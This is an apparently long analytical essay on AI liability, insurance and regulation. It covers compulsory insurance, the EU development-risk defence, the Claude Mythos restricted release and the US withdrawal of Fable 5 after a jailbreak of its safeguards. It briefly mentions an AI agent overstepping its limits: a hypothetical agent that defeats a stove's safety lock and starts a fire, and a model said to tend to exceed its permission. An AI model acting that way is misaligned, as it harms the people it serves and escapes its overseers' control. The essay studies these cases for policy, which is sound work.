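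To pay for such a year, an insurer needs capital in reserve. If keeping 270,000 ready costs 5% a year, the premium has to rise from 30 to about 43. At 8%, the premium reaches 50, the most the buyer will pay. An insurer that cannot raise the capital has to sell fewer policies or set a low limit on each.

### Why a firm might refuse a fair premium

Cheaper insurance would not help if the firm didn't want it. The firm from the previous section gains 60 from a project with a 10% chance of doing 900 of harm to outsiders. It has assets of only 300, so it expects to lose 30 if it goes uninsured. A fair premium for full cover would be 90, so it refuses to buy the insurance. Even if it disliked risk as much as the tool's buyer does, it would pay only 50.

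Partial cover is no more attractive to the firm. A policy with a limit of 300 has a fair premium of 30, but after an accident the victims would take 300 from the insurer and 300 from the firm, and would still be 300 short. The firm would have paid the premium and still lost everything, so the first 600 of cover benefits only the victims.

This is the argument for compulsory insurance. A firm that must buy full cover at a fair premium makes the same choices as one that can pay for all the harm, so it abandons the project at a 10% chance of harm and goes ahead at 2%. The requirement also gives the firm a reason to make the project safer, if the insurer can see the precautions. The better isolation from the earlier example costs 25 and would reduce the premium by 72, so the firm would install it and go ahead.

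Compulsory cover can block worthwhile projects when insurers charge for the worst case. If the true chance of harm is 2% but the insurer fears it is 20%, it will charge a premium of 180, and the firm will give up a project worth 42 to society. The firm could at least offer to pay for a test that might persuade the insurer to charge less.

Requiring companies to buy insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. Congress avoided this in the Price-Anderson Act by requiring reactor owners to buy only as much insurance as the market offered and making them jointly responsible for the next layer. A similar rule for AI today might require about $50 million of private insurance, which would hardly change a large developer's decisions. The second layer would matter much more, because five developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the $15 billion spread across 95 reactors.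 The developer at fault would then bear a fifth of the layer instead of about a hundredth, which would give it more reason to be careful.

### Whether the government can carry the risk more cheaply

Compulsory insurance deals with harm to outsiders. A different argument concerns firms that cannot find cover for their own losses. The lack of cheap insurance does not show that the market has failed, even though these firms would be better off with it. If an insurer charges 43 because capital is expensive, the extra 13 is a real cost, just like staff wages. By Demsetz's rule, the government improves matters only if it can carry the same risk for less.

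Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave a reason to think that it can in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970). The cost of bearing a small risk grows roughly with the square of its size. The tool's buyer, facing the risk alone, would pay 20 more than the expected loss of 30 to avoid it. If two such people each took half the loss, each would pay only about 5 extra, or 10 together. Among 1,000 taxpayers, the extra would total about 0.02. As the number of taxpayers grows, this total falls towards zero, so the government can consider only the average loss.

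This works only if the loss is unrelated to taxpayers' other income and each person's share is small. The first condition fails if the AI failure that triggers the claims also closes businesses and cuts share prices, because taxpayers then get the bill just when they are poorer. The added burden on each person is then proportional to their share of the loss, not to its square. A thousand people who each bear a thousandth of the loss suffer as much in total as one person would bearing all of it, so dividing it further doesn't help.

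AIUC's estimates, as PYMNTS reports them, show how both conditions could fail. Direct damage of $100 billion would come to less than $300 for each of about 340 million Americans, which is manageable. But AIUC thinks the wider loss could reach trillions if insurers withdrew, businesses lost interest in AI and investors left. At $3 trillion, the average share would be nearly $9,000, and taxes can't spread deaths and injuries across the population.

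Private investors can spread risk widely too. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but use their money to cover losses if a specified disaster happens. These bonds would bring in far more money than insurers hold. But the parties must be able to define the disaster in advance, and investors would face the same unknown odds as insurers and presumably want to be compensated for taking them on.

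The government's clearest advantage is that it can borrow after a disaster, so it needn't keep capital ready. But raising taxes has a cost, because people work and invest less. If each unit of revenue costs the economy a further 0.25, a 10% chance of having to raise 270,000 adds about 7 to the cost of each policy, compared with about 13 for the private insurer. If the further cost is 0.5, the government is slightly more expensive. Which insurer is cheaper therefore depends on the costs of taxation and capital. Being able to borrow doesn't help the government judge whether the chance of harm is 1% or 20%.

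### What a public backstop does to care

Some insurance officials have called for a government backstop for AI, according to Hindustan Times. Under a backstop, the government promises to pay losses above some level. If the public takes on part of the loss without charging for it, developers will take more risk.

A liability cap has the same effect because it makes a solvent firm judgment-proof by law. If the law caps a rich firm's liability for the 900 of harm at 300, the firm expects to pay 30 instead of 90 and goes ahead, just like the firm that cannot pay more. If the government charged the firm 60 to cover the remaining 600, the firm would again face a total expected cost of 90 and would stay out. But to set that charge, the government needs to know the probability of harm. If that probability could be either 1% or 20%, the right charge could be either 6 or 120.

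The government could wait until after a disaster to collect the money from the industry, as the Price-Anderson Act does with reactor owners. Nobody then has to know the odds in advance, but careful developers pay for careless ones, and a large enough disaster could leave few able to pay. Some people in government and the AI industry oppose any liability shield for developers, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, because they think liability makes developers manage risk properly. That objection is much weaker against a backstop that developers pay for than against a free cap on liability. A backstop also weakens incentives less if it covers only losses beyond what a developer could pay itself, since the developer would lose everything before the government paid anything.

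### How insurers try to find out more

Insurers can also learn more about a risk before they cover it, and they often run simulation tests to estimate how frequently a model makes mistakes. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes an underwriting process that also uses outside evaluations and certificates, and gives customers with better controls better terms and prices. An essay published by LawAI, whose author works for AIUC, compares this to car insurers monitoring how customers drive. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical that insurers will do much to make AI safer.

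Tests are much better at measuring common errors than rare disasters. An insurer who runs 1,000 simulations has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Insurers also gain nothing from preventing losses above the policy limit. If the limit is 300 and isolation that costs 25 would cut expected claims from 30 to 6, the insurer would save only 24 and would not pay for it, even though it would prevent 72 of expected harm. Insurers who sell $50 million policies therefore have little reason to study billion-dollar accidents.

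Insurance can even discourage company directors from learning about risks. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety problem reported internally. The threat of losing cover might make directors fix problems, but it might also make them prefer not to receive the reports.

The US Treasury already collects some of the missing information for terrorism. Each year it describes an imagined attack and asks insurers how much the attack would cost them. Most insurers in the terrorism insurance market have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests the same exercise for AI. The exercise would show whether one event could bring claims on many policies at once, which insurers with silent cover may not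 know, but it would not show how likely a disaster is.

In September, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a broader plan, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). It proposes an AI incident database at the federal standards agency NIST, and a group of federal and state officials to address exclusions before their wording becomes standard. It also calls for licensed independent organisations to check companies against standards that an auditor can verify, and for a layered federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for catastrophic losses that strike many policyholders at once.

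The database is the easiest of these proposals to justify. Every insurer could use it, none has enough reason to pay for it alone, and the government could build it without knowing the odds of a disaster. The independent checks address ordinary asymmetric information, since Allen notes that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist. The backstop is harder to defend because, although it would let insurers offer more cover, a developer with too few assets to pay for a disaster would still have no reason to buy that cover unless Congress also required it, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear operators.

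## The European defence for dangers nobody could have discovered

Liability insurance pays victims nothing if the insured company isn't liable. In most of the European Union, the maker of a defective product can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. It is a rule for shared ignorance, because it applies only when neither the maker, its customers nor the authorities could have known about the danger.

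The EU kept the defence when it rewrote its product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Each member state must pass its own law to implement it.

### What the new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here in its final text before signature, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. "Product" now includes software, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, treat companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability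 by listing every conceivable danger in a warning. Member states may not cap what a manufacturer owes, whereas the US Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents.

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it to recover its costs from the July break-in.

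The directive treats asymmetric information and shared ignorance differently. Makers usually know more about their products than the people injured by them, so courts can order makers to disclose evidence. If a defect is still excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows it is likely. The development-risk defence applies when nobody, including the maker, could have discovered the danger.

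### What the maker has to prove

Under Article 11, a maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the maker knew. The EU's Court of Justice set that standard in a 1997 case against the United Kingdom. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European maker could not be expected to know about. Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, observes that machine translation now makes it harder to claim ignorance.

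Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge at the time of sale counted. The new directive also mentions the period in which the product is within the maker's control, which lasts for as long as the maker can supply updates. If a researcher publishes a dangerous flaw in an AI model six months after its release, the developer probably can't use the defence for later injuries. Article 11 joins the two with "or", so a developer might argue that ignorance at release is enough, but the matching recital mentions only the period of control.

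Makers can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The European Union removed that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the maker's control, and the recitals include machine-learning algorithms among these causes. A developer therefore can't avoid liability just because its model learned the harmful behaviour after release. The developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, because this exception doesn't affect the development-risk defence. If learning changes a model substantially, it counts as a new product under the recitals from that moment.

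### Which countries have kept the defence

European governments have disagreed about the defence since the 1970s. Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to the debate over thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that doctors prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies there were born with malformations. A 1976 proposal would have made companies liable even for undetectable defects. The 1985 directive included the defence but let each country reject it, and Spain, France and Germany did so for medicines and certain other products.

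Countries can keep existing exceptions to this defence under the new directive if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New exceptions must cover specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A government could therefore propose to deny the defence to makers of AI systems, but it would have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion, which is not binding.

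A survey by Reed Smith lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing their laws by early September. Twelve more countries had published drafts, and the other twelve had not. Finland was keeping its longstanding exclusion of the defence, and Hungary had limited the defence for medicines. Most other drafts kept the defence. In June, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, had listed it as one of the main points on which drafts differed.

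Germany has since passed its law, as the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, confirms in its statement *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The Bundestag had scheduled the vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. The German draft kept the defence except for genetically engineered products, and the change the Social Democrats said they had won concerned disclosure by public authorities.

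None of the departures that Lanphear and colleagues list is aimed at AI, though Finland's presumably covers it along with everything else. If the same model injured one person in Finland and another in Germany in the same way, its developer could therefore be liable only to the person in Finland.

### The case for the defence

Supporters of the defence argue that liability can't make a firm guard against a danger that nobody can know about. They say it only adds to the cost of new products, so firms will develop fewer of them.

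The second point depends on who bears the risk and what it costs them. In the base example, liability preserves the gain of 30 if the seller can carry the risk at its average cost. But if an insurer unsure of the odds charges 60, the seller's total cost is 100, which equals the tool's value to the buyer, so no gain remains. With the defence, the buyer bears the risk. He would pay 50 to avoid it, so a gain of 10 remains.

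This argument works only if the buyer is the person who gets hurt and knows roughly how large the risk is. The directive also protects bystanders, whose losses the price doesn't reflect.

A seller can also know how often hidden dangers occur without knowing what they are. Suppose one new tool in ten has a defect that nobody could have found. A liable seller could add 30 to the price of every tool without knowing which defect to expect, and only customers who value the tool at more than its full cost would buy it. With AI, the difficulty is estimating the average loss, and insurers face the same difficulty.

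### How the defence can punish research

The strongest objection is that what firms know depends partly on what they choose to study. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Steven Shavell showed that strict liability gives a firm the right incentive to learn about a danger, because the firm pays for both the research and any harm the research might have prevented. Under negligence, the incentive depends on what the court examines, and a firm may prefer not to learn about a danger if the court considers only how it acted on what it knew.

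This effect can be large. In the earlier example of a project that puts outsiders at risk, if no existing test can show whether the chance of harm is 2% or 18%, a strictly liable firm will pay up to 21 to invent one.

Now suppose the firm has the defence. If it stays ignorant, it owes nothing and gains 60. If it invents the test, the danger becomes discoverable and the firm loses the defence. It then gains 42 if the chance of harm is 2% and abandons the project if it is 18%, for an average gain of 21. The test therefore leaves the firm 39 worse off, even if inventing it costs nothing. Society is 51 better off with the test, because it gains 21 on average instead of losing 30 when the project goes ahead untested.

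If the test already exists, however, the danger is discoverable whether or not this firm looks for it, so the firm can't use the defence and has the same reason to run the test as a strictly liable firm. The defence therefore discourages firms from inventing new tests but not from running known ones. This matters for AI because developers invent many of the tests themselves. They do have other reasons to invent them, including their reputation and the risk that an outsider will find the danger soon after release.

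### Asbestos and *Beshada*

The New Jersey Supreme Court relied partly on this argument in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Workers who had become ill from asbestos sued its makers for failing to warn them. The makers replied that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the asbestos. Without deciding whether that was true, the court ruled that the makers could be liable either way.

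The court gave three reasons. The makers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, and juries would avoid a confusing argument about what science could have discovered decades earlier. The first reason is weak for past sales, because the makers could not go back and raise the price of asbestos sold in the 1940s. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the ruling. But the third reason was a good one in this case. Letters from the 1930s show asbestos executives discussing how to keep information about the danger out of print, so at least part of the supposed ignorance was secrecy.

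Later courts mostly rejected the ruling. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that stained children's teeth, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. It held drug makers responsible only for dangers they knew or should have known about, but required them to prove that the information had not been available. In 1991, California's Supreme Court let asbestos makers argue that the danger had been unknowable. Massachusetts abandoned liability for unknowable risks in 1998, but Montana's court had refused the defence in 1997. Most American states ended up with a rule closer to the European one than to *Beshada*.

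### Judging by hindsight

Omri Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998) considers whether courts should judge a product by what people knew when it was sold or by what they know at trial. If the court still asks whether the maker was careful, using later knowledge can have a different effect from strict liability, even though the two sound similar.

Suppose the tool in the base example has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous and is otherwise safe. If it is dangerous, it has a 30% chance of doing 300 of harm, so the average chance of harm is still 10%. A precaution costs 25 and cuts the danger by two thirds, which saves 20 on average, so it isn't worth buying.

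If the tool hurts somebody, everyone at the trial will know that it was the dangerous kind, for which the precaution would have saved 60. A court that uses this knowledge will call the seller careless for omitting the precaution. The seller expects to pay 30 in damages without the precaution and none with it, so he spends 25 on the precaution, which is 5 more per tool than it saves on average. Under strict liability, he would expect to pay 30 without the precaution and 35 with it (25 for the precaution plus 10 in remaining damages), so he would correctly leave it out. A court that wants makers to pay for unknown dangers does better to hold them liable regardless of care than to decide that they should have known.

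Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later, which prevents one kind of hindsight. But judges who decide whether a defect could have been discovered will already know what it was, and dangers often look obvious once found.

### A model with an ability that no test had found

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that controls a home's devices and starts a fire by turning on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. Suppose the agent got past the stove's safety lock, though no test before its release had shown it could. The injured resident sues the developer.

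| What people knew before the fire | Under the directive's defence | Under *Beshada* |
|---|---|---|
| A published test would have revealed the ability, but nobody ran it | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| No existing method could have revealed it | Resident bears the loss | Developer pays |
| Somebody reported it after release, while the developer could still update the model | Developer probably pays | Developer pays |

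The two rules clearly differ only in the second row. That row may cover only the earliest victims, because later ones can point to the first fire, but there could be many early victims if copies of the model run in a million homes. The directive lets countries compensate these people through special schemes, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would give the developer no reason to look for the danger unless the developer's contributions depended on its safety record.

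Whether a case belongs in the first row or the second is often unclear. It is sensible to treat a danger as discoverable when an existing method, applied to this kind of product, would have found it. If any conceivable test counted, no danger would be undiscoverable, because a lucky test might reveal almost anything. Counting only the tests that somebody has run would let a developer protect itself by not looking.

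By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to exceed its permission was probably discoverable, since OpenAI's later test for it doesn't seem to have needed any new science. A developer would have a better case if an ability appeared only with a prompting technique invented a year after release. Thalidomide shows how easily people can confuse discoverable dangers with undiscoverable ones. Izquierdo Grau writes that the drug's maker ran no animal or human trials before selling it. Other accounts mention some animal tests, but none on pregnant animals.

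### Knowing the kind of danger but not the defect

Developers know that models sometimes have abilities nobody has found, without knowing which ones. European courts have disagreed about whether such general knowledge defeats the defence. In 2001, London's High Court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags. The judge ruled that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. A Dutch court had accepted the defence in 1999 for blood infected with HIV that no test could yet detect.

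Izquierdo Grau takes the stricter view for AI, arguing that unpredictability is an implicit risk in any product with AI, so a maker can't call it unknown. A European Union recital supports him by holding makers liable when they design a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. But the recital explains what counts as a defect, not when the defence applies. If general unpredictability always defeated the defence, AI developers could hardly ever use it. The legislators could have excluded AI from Article 11 if they had wanted that.

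American negligence law has a similar problem with foreseeability, the requirement that a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm. The resident's lawyer would describe the danger broadly, as an agent causing physical injury, and the developer's lawyer narrowly, as this agent defeating this lock. Abungu wants courts to use the broad description when deciding whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care, and reports that Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch also think foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough.

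Abungu argues that developers chose to build opaque systems, often putting performance ahead of predictability, so they should not benefit from the resulting surprises. This is persuasive when a more predictable design would have done the job. It is less persuasive for the most capable models because, as the article also explains, researchers can fully work out the mechanisms only of small networks and simple tasks. Developers of the most capable models may have had to choose between building an opaque model and not building one at all.

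Under Abungu's proposal, the resident would still have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was closely enough connected to that failure. A developer could still win if it had run every sensible test, but it could not defend running none by pointing out that nobody had predicted this particular fire.

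## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Courts decide who pays after a hidden danger hurts somebody, but a developer can limit the damage in advance by giving a new product to a few customers first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models that the company considered safe enough to release.

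### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

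An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems, and many of the victims would not be Anthropic's customers. Anthropic therefore did not put the model on general sale. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. The partners were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own systems before similar models became widely available.

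Anthropic knew much more than the public about what the model could do, but it couldn't describe unfixed flaws without helping attackers. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. Readers have to trust Anthropic's account until it releases the details, when anyone can compute the code again and check that the details haven't changed.

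The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for holding the model back. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to the missing details. Some outside evidence counts against his claim that Mythos was no better than other models. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison is loose, since the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have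 searched harder the second time.

### What Anthropic and its partners learned

In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Most of the checking it described was of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They confirmed about 91% as real and 62% as serious.

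Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 75. The usual 90-day period for repairs had only just begun, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. After five months, the security company VulnCheck concluded that 9.8% of all findings, regardless of severity, had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had been repaired. Anthropic could hardly have learned this by testing the model on its own, because the delay came from the people who had to check and repair the code.

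On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. A week later, it released two new versions, Claude Mythos 5 for trusted Glasswing partners only and Claude Fable 5 for general sale. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

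On 22 May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Eighteen days later, it judged that its own safeguards were strong enough. The company says it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards had improved enough to justify the change.

### How the government withdrew Fable 5

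On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When this failed, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night.

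The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the order was probably based on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters to control sales of chips to China, but never so broadly.

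On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that the restrictions ended through informal negotiation, and cites legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Anthropic said during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process.

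### What each side knew in June

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that it was about to release Fable, and that officials had not objected. Amazon's report then gave officials new evidence. According to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models but did not describe the threat.

Anthropic knew a lot about the abilities of other models. It immediately argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing special about Fable, and later tests supported this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the report's one working demonstration of an attack. If so, blocking Fable prevented very little harm, since an attacker could have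 used a model that was still on sale. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government had overreacted.

But officials may have worried about the next jailbreak. One told Axios that no other model met the standard Mythos had set. Even a harmless jailbreak shows that safeguards can fail, and Fable's safeguards restricted a model with abilities that Anthropic had recently considered too dangerous to release. Nobody knew how much a minor jailbreak raised the chance of a serious one. A person familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident", while Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases.

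The dispute was therefore partly about evidence that one side could show the other, and partly about how to interpret evidence both had seen. Two weeks of talks seem to have helped with the first part. Anthropic says that government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed both were extremely strong. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. One criterion on the scale is how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

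### A trial in two periods

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models what a regulator should do when she and a developer disagree about an unknown danger. The developer is a monopolist who can sell AI software to some or all of N identical households in each of two periods. A user gets a benefit *u* and suffers a private harm of unknown size, which she expects to be *i*. The user will therefore pay up to *u* − *i*, and the developer charges that price.

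Each user also does some harm to every household, including those that bought nothing. If the expected harm to each household is *h*, one more user adds a total expected harm of N × *h* across the N households. The developer bears either none of this harm or as much as one household does. It is also more optimistic than society, so it expects *h* to be smaller.

Without regulation, a developer that bears none of the harm sells to everyone immediately. If it bears as much harm as one household and there are a million households, it considers only about a millionth of the total harm, and it underestimates even that share. An immediate full release is worthwhile for society only if *u* − *i* is at least as large as the combined harm to all the households and the developer.

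If the expected harm is larger than that, a small trial may still be worthwhile, because the developer can withdraw the software in the second period. The trial's chance of producing information is (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *m* is the number of users, *κ* is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and *α* is between 0 and 1. Early users therefore raise that chance more than later ones do. With *α* at 0.5, a trial with *κ*/4 users has a 50% chance of producing information.

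The earlier example of a project that endangers outsiders illustrates this. A launch is worth 60 to the firm and may cause 900 of harm, and the chance of harm is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. Suppose these figures describe one period, both periods count equally, and harm rises in proportion to the number of customers. Society loses 30 on average from a full launch in the first period, so it loses 30*s* from a trial with a share *s* of the customers. If the trial reveals the true chance of harm, the firm launches in the second period only if that chance is 2%. Such a launch is worth 42 to society and happens half the time, so it adds 21 on average. If the trial reveals nothing, the firm should withdraw, because a launch would still lose 30 on average.

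Suppose also that only a full release is certain to reveal the truth and *α* is 0.5. The trial then reveals the truth with probability √*s*, so society expects to gain 21√*s* − 30*s*. The best trial includes about 12% of customers, has a 35% chance of revealing the truth and is worth about 3.7. Society gains nothing from a ban and loses 60 if an unregulated firm launches in both periods. If a trial with 10% of customers were certain to reveal the truth, it would be worth 18.

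Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can reach the best outcome with a two-stage rule. She first either allows a full release or limits the number of users in a trial. After the trial, she either approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

They describe this as intervening only when uncertainty is high, which could be misleading. In their model, harm is the square of a number that averages zero, so more uncertainty means more expected harm. The regulator in the example has a reason to intervene because a launch loses 30 on average and the losses fall on outsiders. A trial is better than a ban because the chance of harm is uncertain. If everyone knew that the chance was exactly 10%, a launch would still lose 30 on average, but nobody would learn anything from a trial, so a ban would be best.

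### Whether Glasswing was such a trial

Guerreiro and colleagues proposed the two-stage rule in the March 2025 version of their paper, a year before Glasswing. They write that many people at the time doubted that a firm would restrict a product to learn about its risks to society, and they cite Glasswing as evidence that firms do.

Glasswing fits the model only partly. In the model, a trial provides information but doesn't make the product safer. But Anthropic wanted its partners to repair software flaws, which would reduce the harm from Mythos and from any similar AI system. It also never planned to put Mythos Preview on general sale.

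The model helps to explain why a company might restrict a product voluntarily. A developer that bore none of the harm would never run a trial, so Anthropic must have expected to suffer in some way from a careless release, or to gain something from the restriction. Its reputation, possible lawsuits, its staff's concern for safety and the desire for publicity that Schneier suspects could all have played a part. None of these would necessarily lead it to choose the right number of users. In the model, a developer that runs a trial without regulation makes it too large, mainly because it ignores the harm to everyone else, but also because it is optimistic about its own share of the harm.

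### Why fines fail when beliefs are hidden

The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a charge equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax. Guerreiro and colleagues confirm that a fine for actual harm works if the developer and society have the same beliefs, in which case it has the same effect as strict liability.

But a fine deters a firm only as much as the firm expects to pay it. Suppose the launch is worth 60, the harm is 900 and the fine is also 900:

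| Firm's estimate of the chance of harm | Expected fine | Does it launch? | Fine needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | No | More than 600 |
| 2% | 18 | Yes | More than 3,000 |

To stop the more optimistic firm, the fine has to be more than 3.3 times the harm. The regulator can't tell which firm she faces, and if she sets the fine at 3,000 for everyone, she will also stop some worthwhile projects. A launch with a true 4% chance of harm is worth 24 to society (60 less 36), but a firm that knows the risk expects to pay 120 in fines and doesn't launch. A fine of 3,000 also worsens the judgment-proof problem, because a firm needs assets of 3,000 to pay it.

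The regulator can avoid part of the problem by charging the firm in advance, based on her estimate. In the first period, she could charge 90 for a full launch and proportionally less for a launch to fewer users. If a trial shows that the chance of harm is 2%, she could charge 18 in the second period. A firm that shares her uncertainty would then choose the ideal trial, with 12% of customers. But a firm that is sure the chance is 2% expects the trial to lead to approval, so it values a successful trial at 42 instead of 21 and would include 49% of customers. By the regulator's estimate, the extra harm from such a large trial cancels out the full value of the information it provides.

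She could correct this by charging the confident firm 120 in the first period. But if she charged everyone 120, the unsure firm would shrink its trial to 3% of customers. If she asked firms what they believed, the confident firm would pretend to be unsure and pay 90.

A limit of 12% avoids this difficulty. If neither firm pays for the harm, both want to sell to more people than the limit allows, so both run a trial of exactly the right size. The regulator doesn't need to know what either firm believes. A tax that took all the revenue from sales above the limit would have the same effect, but it would in practice be a limit.

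To choose the limit, the regulator still needs to know what the software is worth, how fast a trial produces information and how much harm to expect. These are hard to estimate for a new technology, and a developer that wants a larger trial has a reason to mislead her about them.

### When the developer's optimism is knowledge

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer and the regulator hold their initial beliefs "dogmatically", so hearing that the developer is more optimistic gives the regulator no reason to change her mind. But a developer may be optimistic because it has run a test that the regulator hasn't seen, in which case the problem is asymmetric information.

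Suppose the developer has tested its software with a method that is right 90% of the time, and the result was a 2% chance of harm. A regulator who thought 2% and 18% equally likely should then lower her average estimate from 10% to 3.6%. Expected harm falls to about 32, and an immediate launch is worth about 28 to society. Requiring a trial would lose most of that gain in the first period.

A firm that hadn't run the test could make the same claim, so the regulator needs to see the evidence. Anthropic's claim about weaker models in June was relatively easy to check, because anyone with access to those models and to Amazon's report could repeat the experiment. Liability can also reveal that a firm is lying about risk. A firm that secretly thinks the chance of harm is 10% won't launch if it must pay for the harm. But a firm that sincerely and wrongly believes the chance is 2% will launch, just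 like one that knows it is 2%. Fines therefore work well against dishonest developers but badly against overconfident ones. Guerreiro and colleagues say that fines perform well when developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them only slightly.

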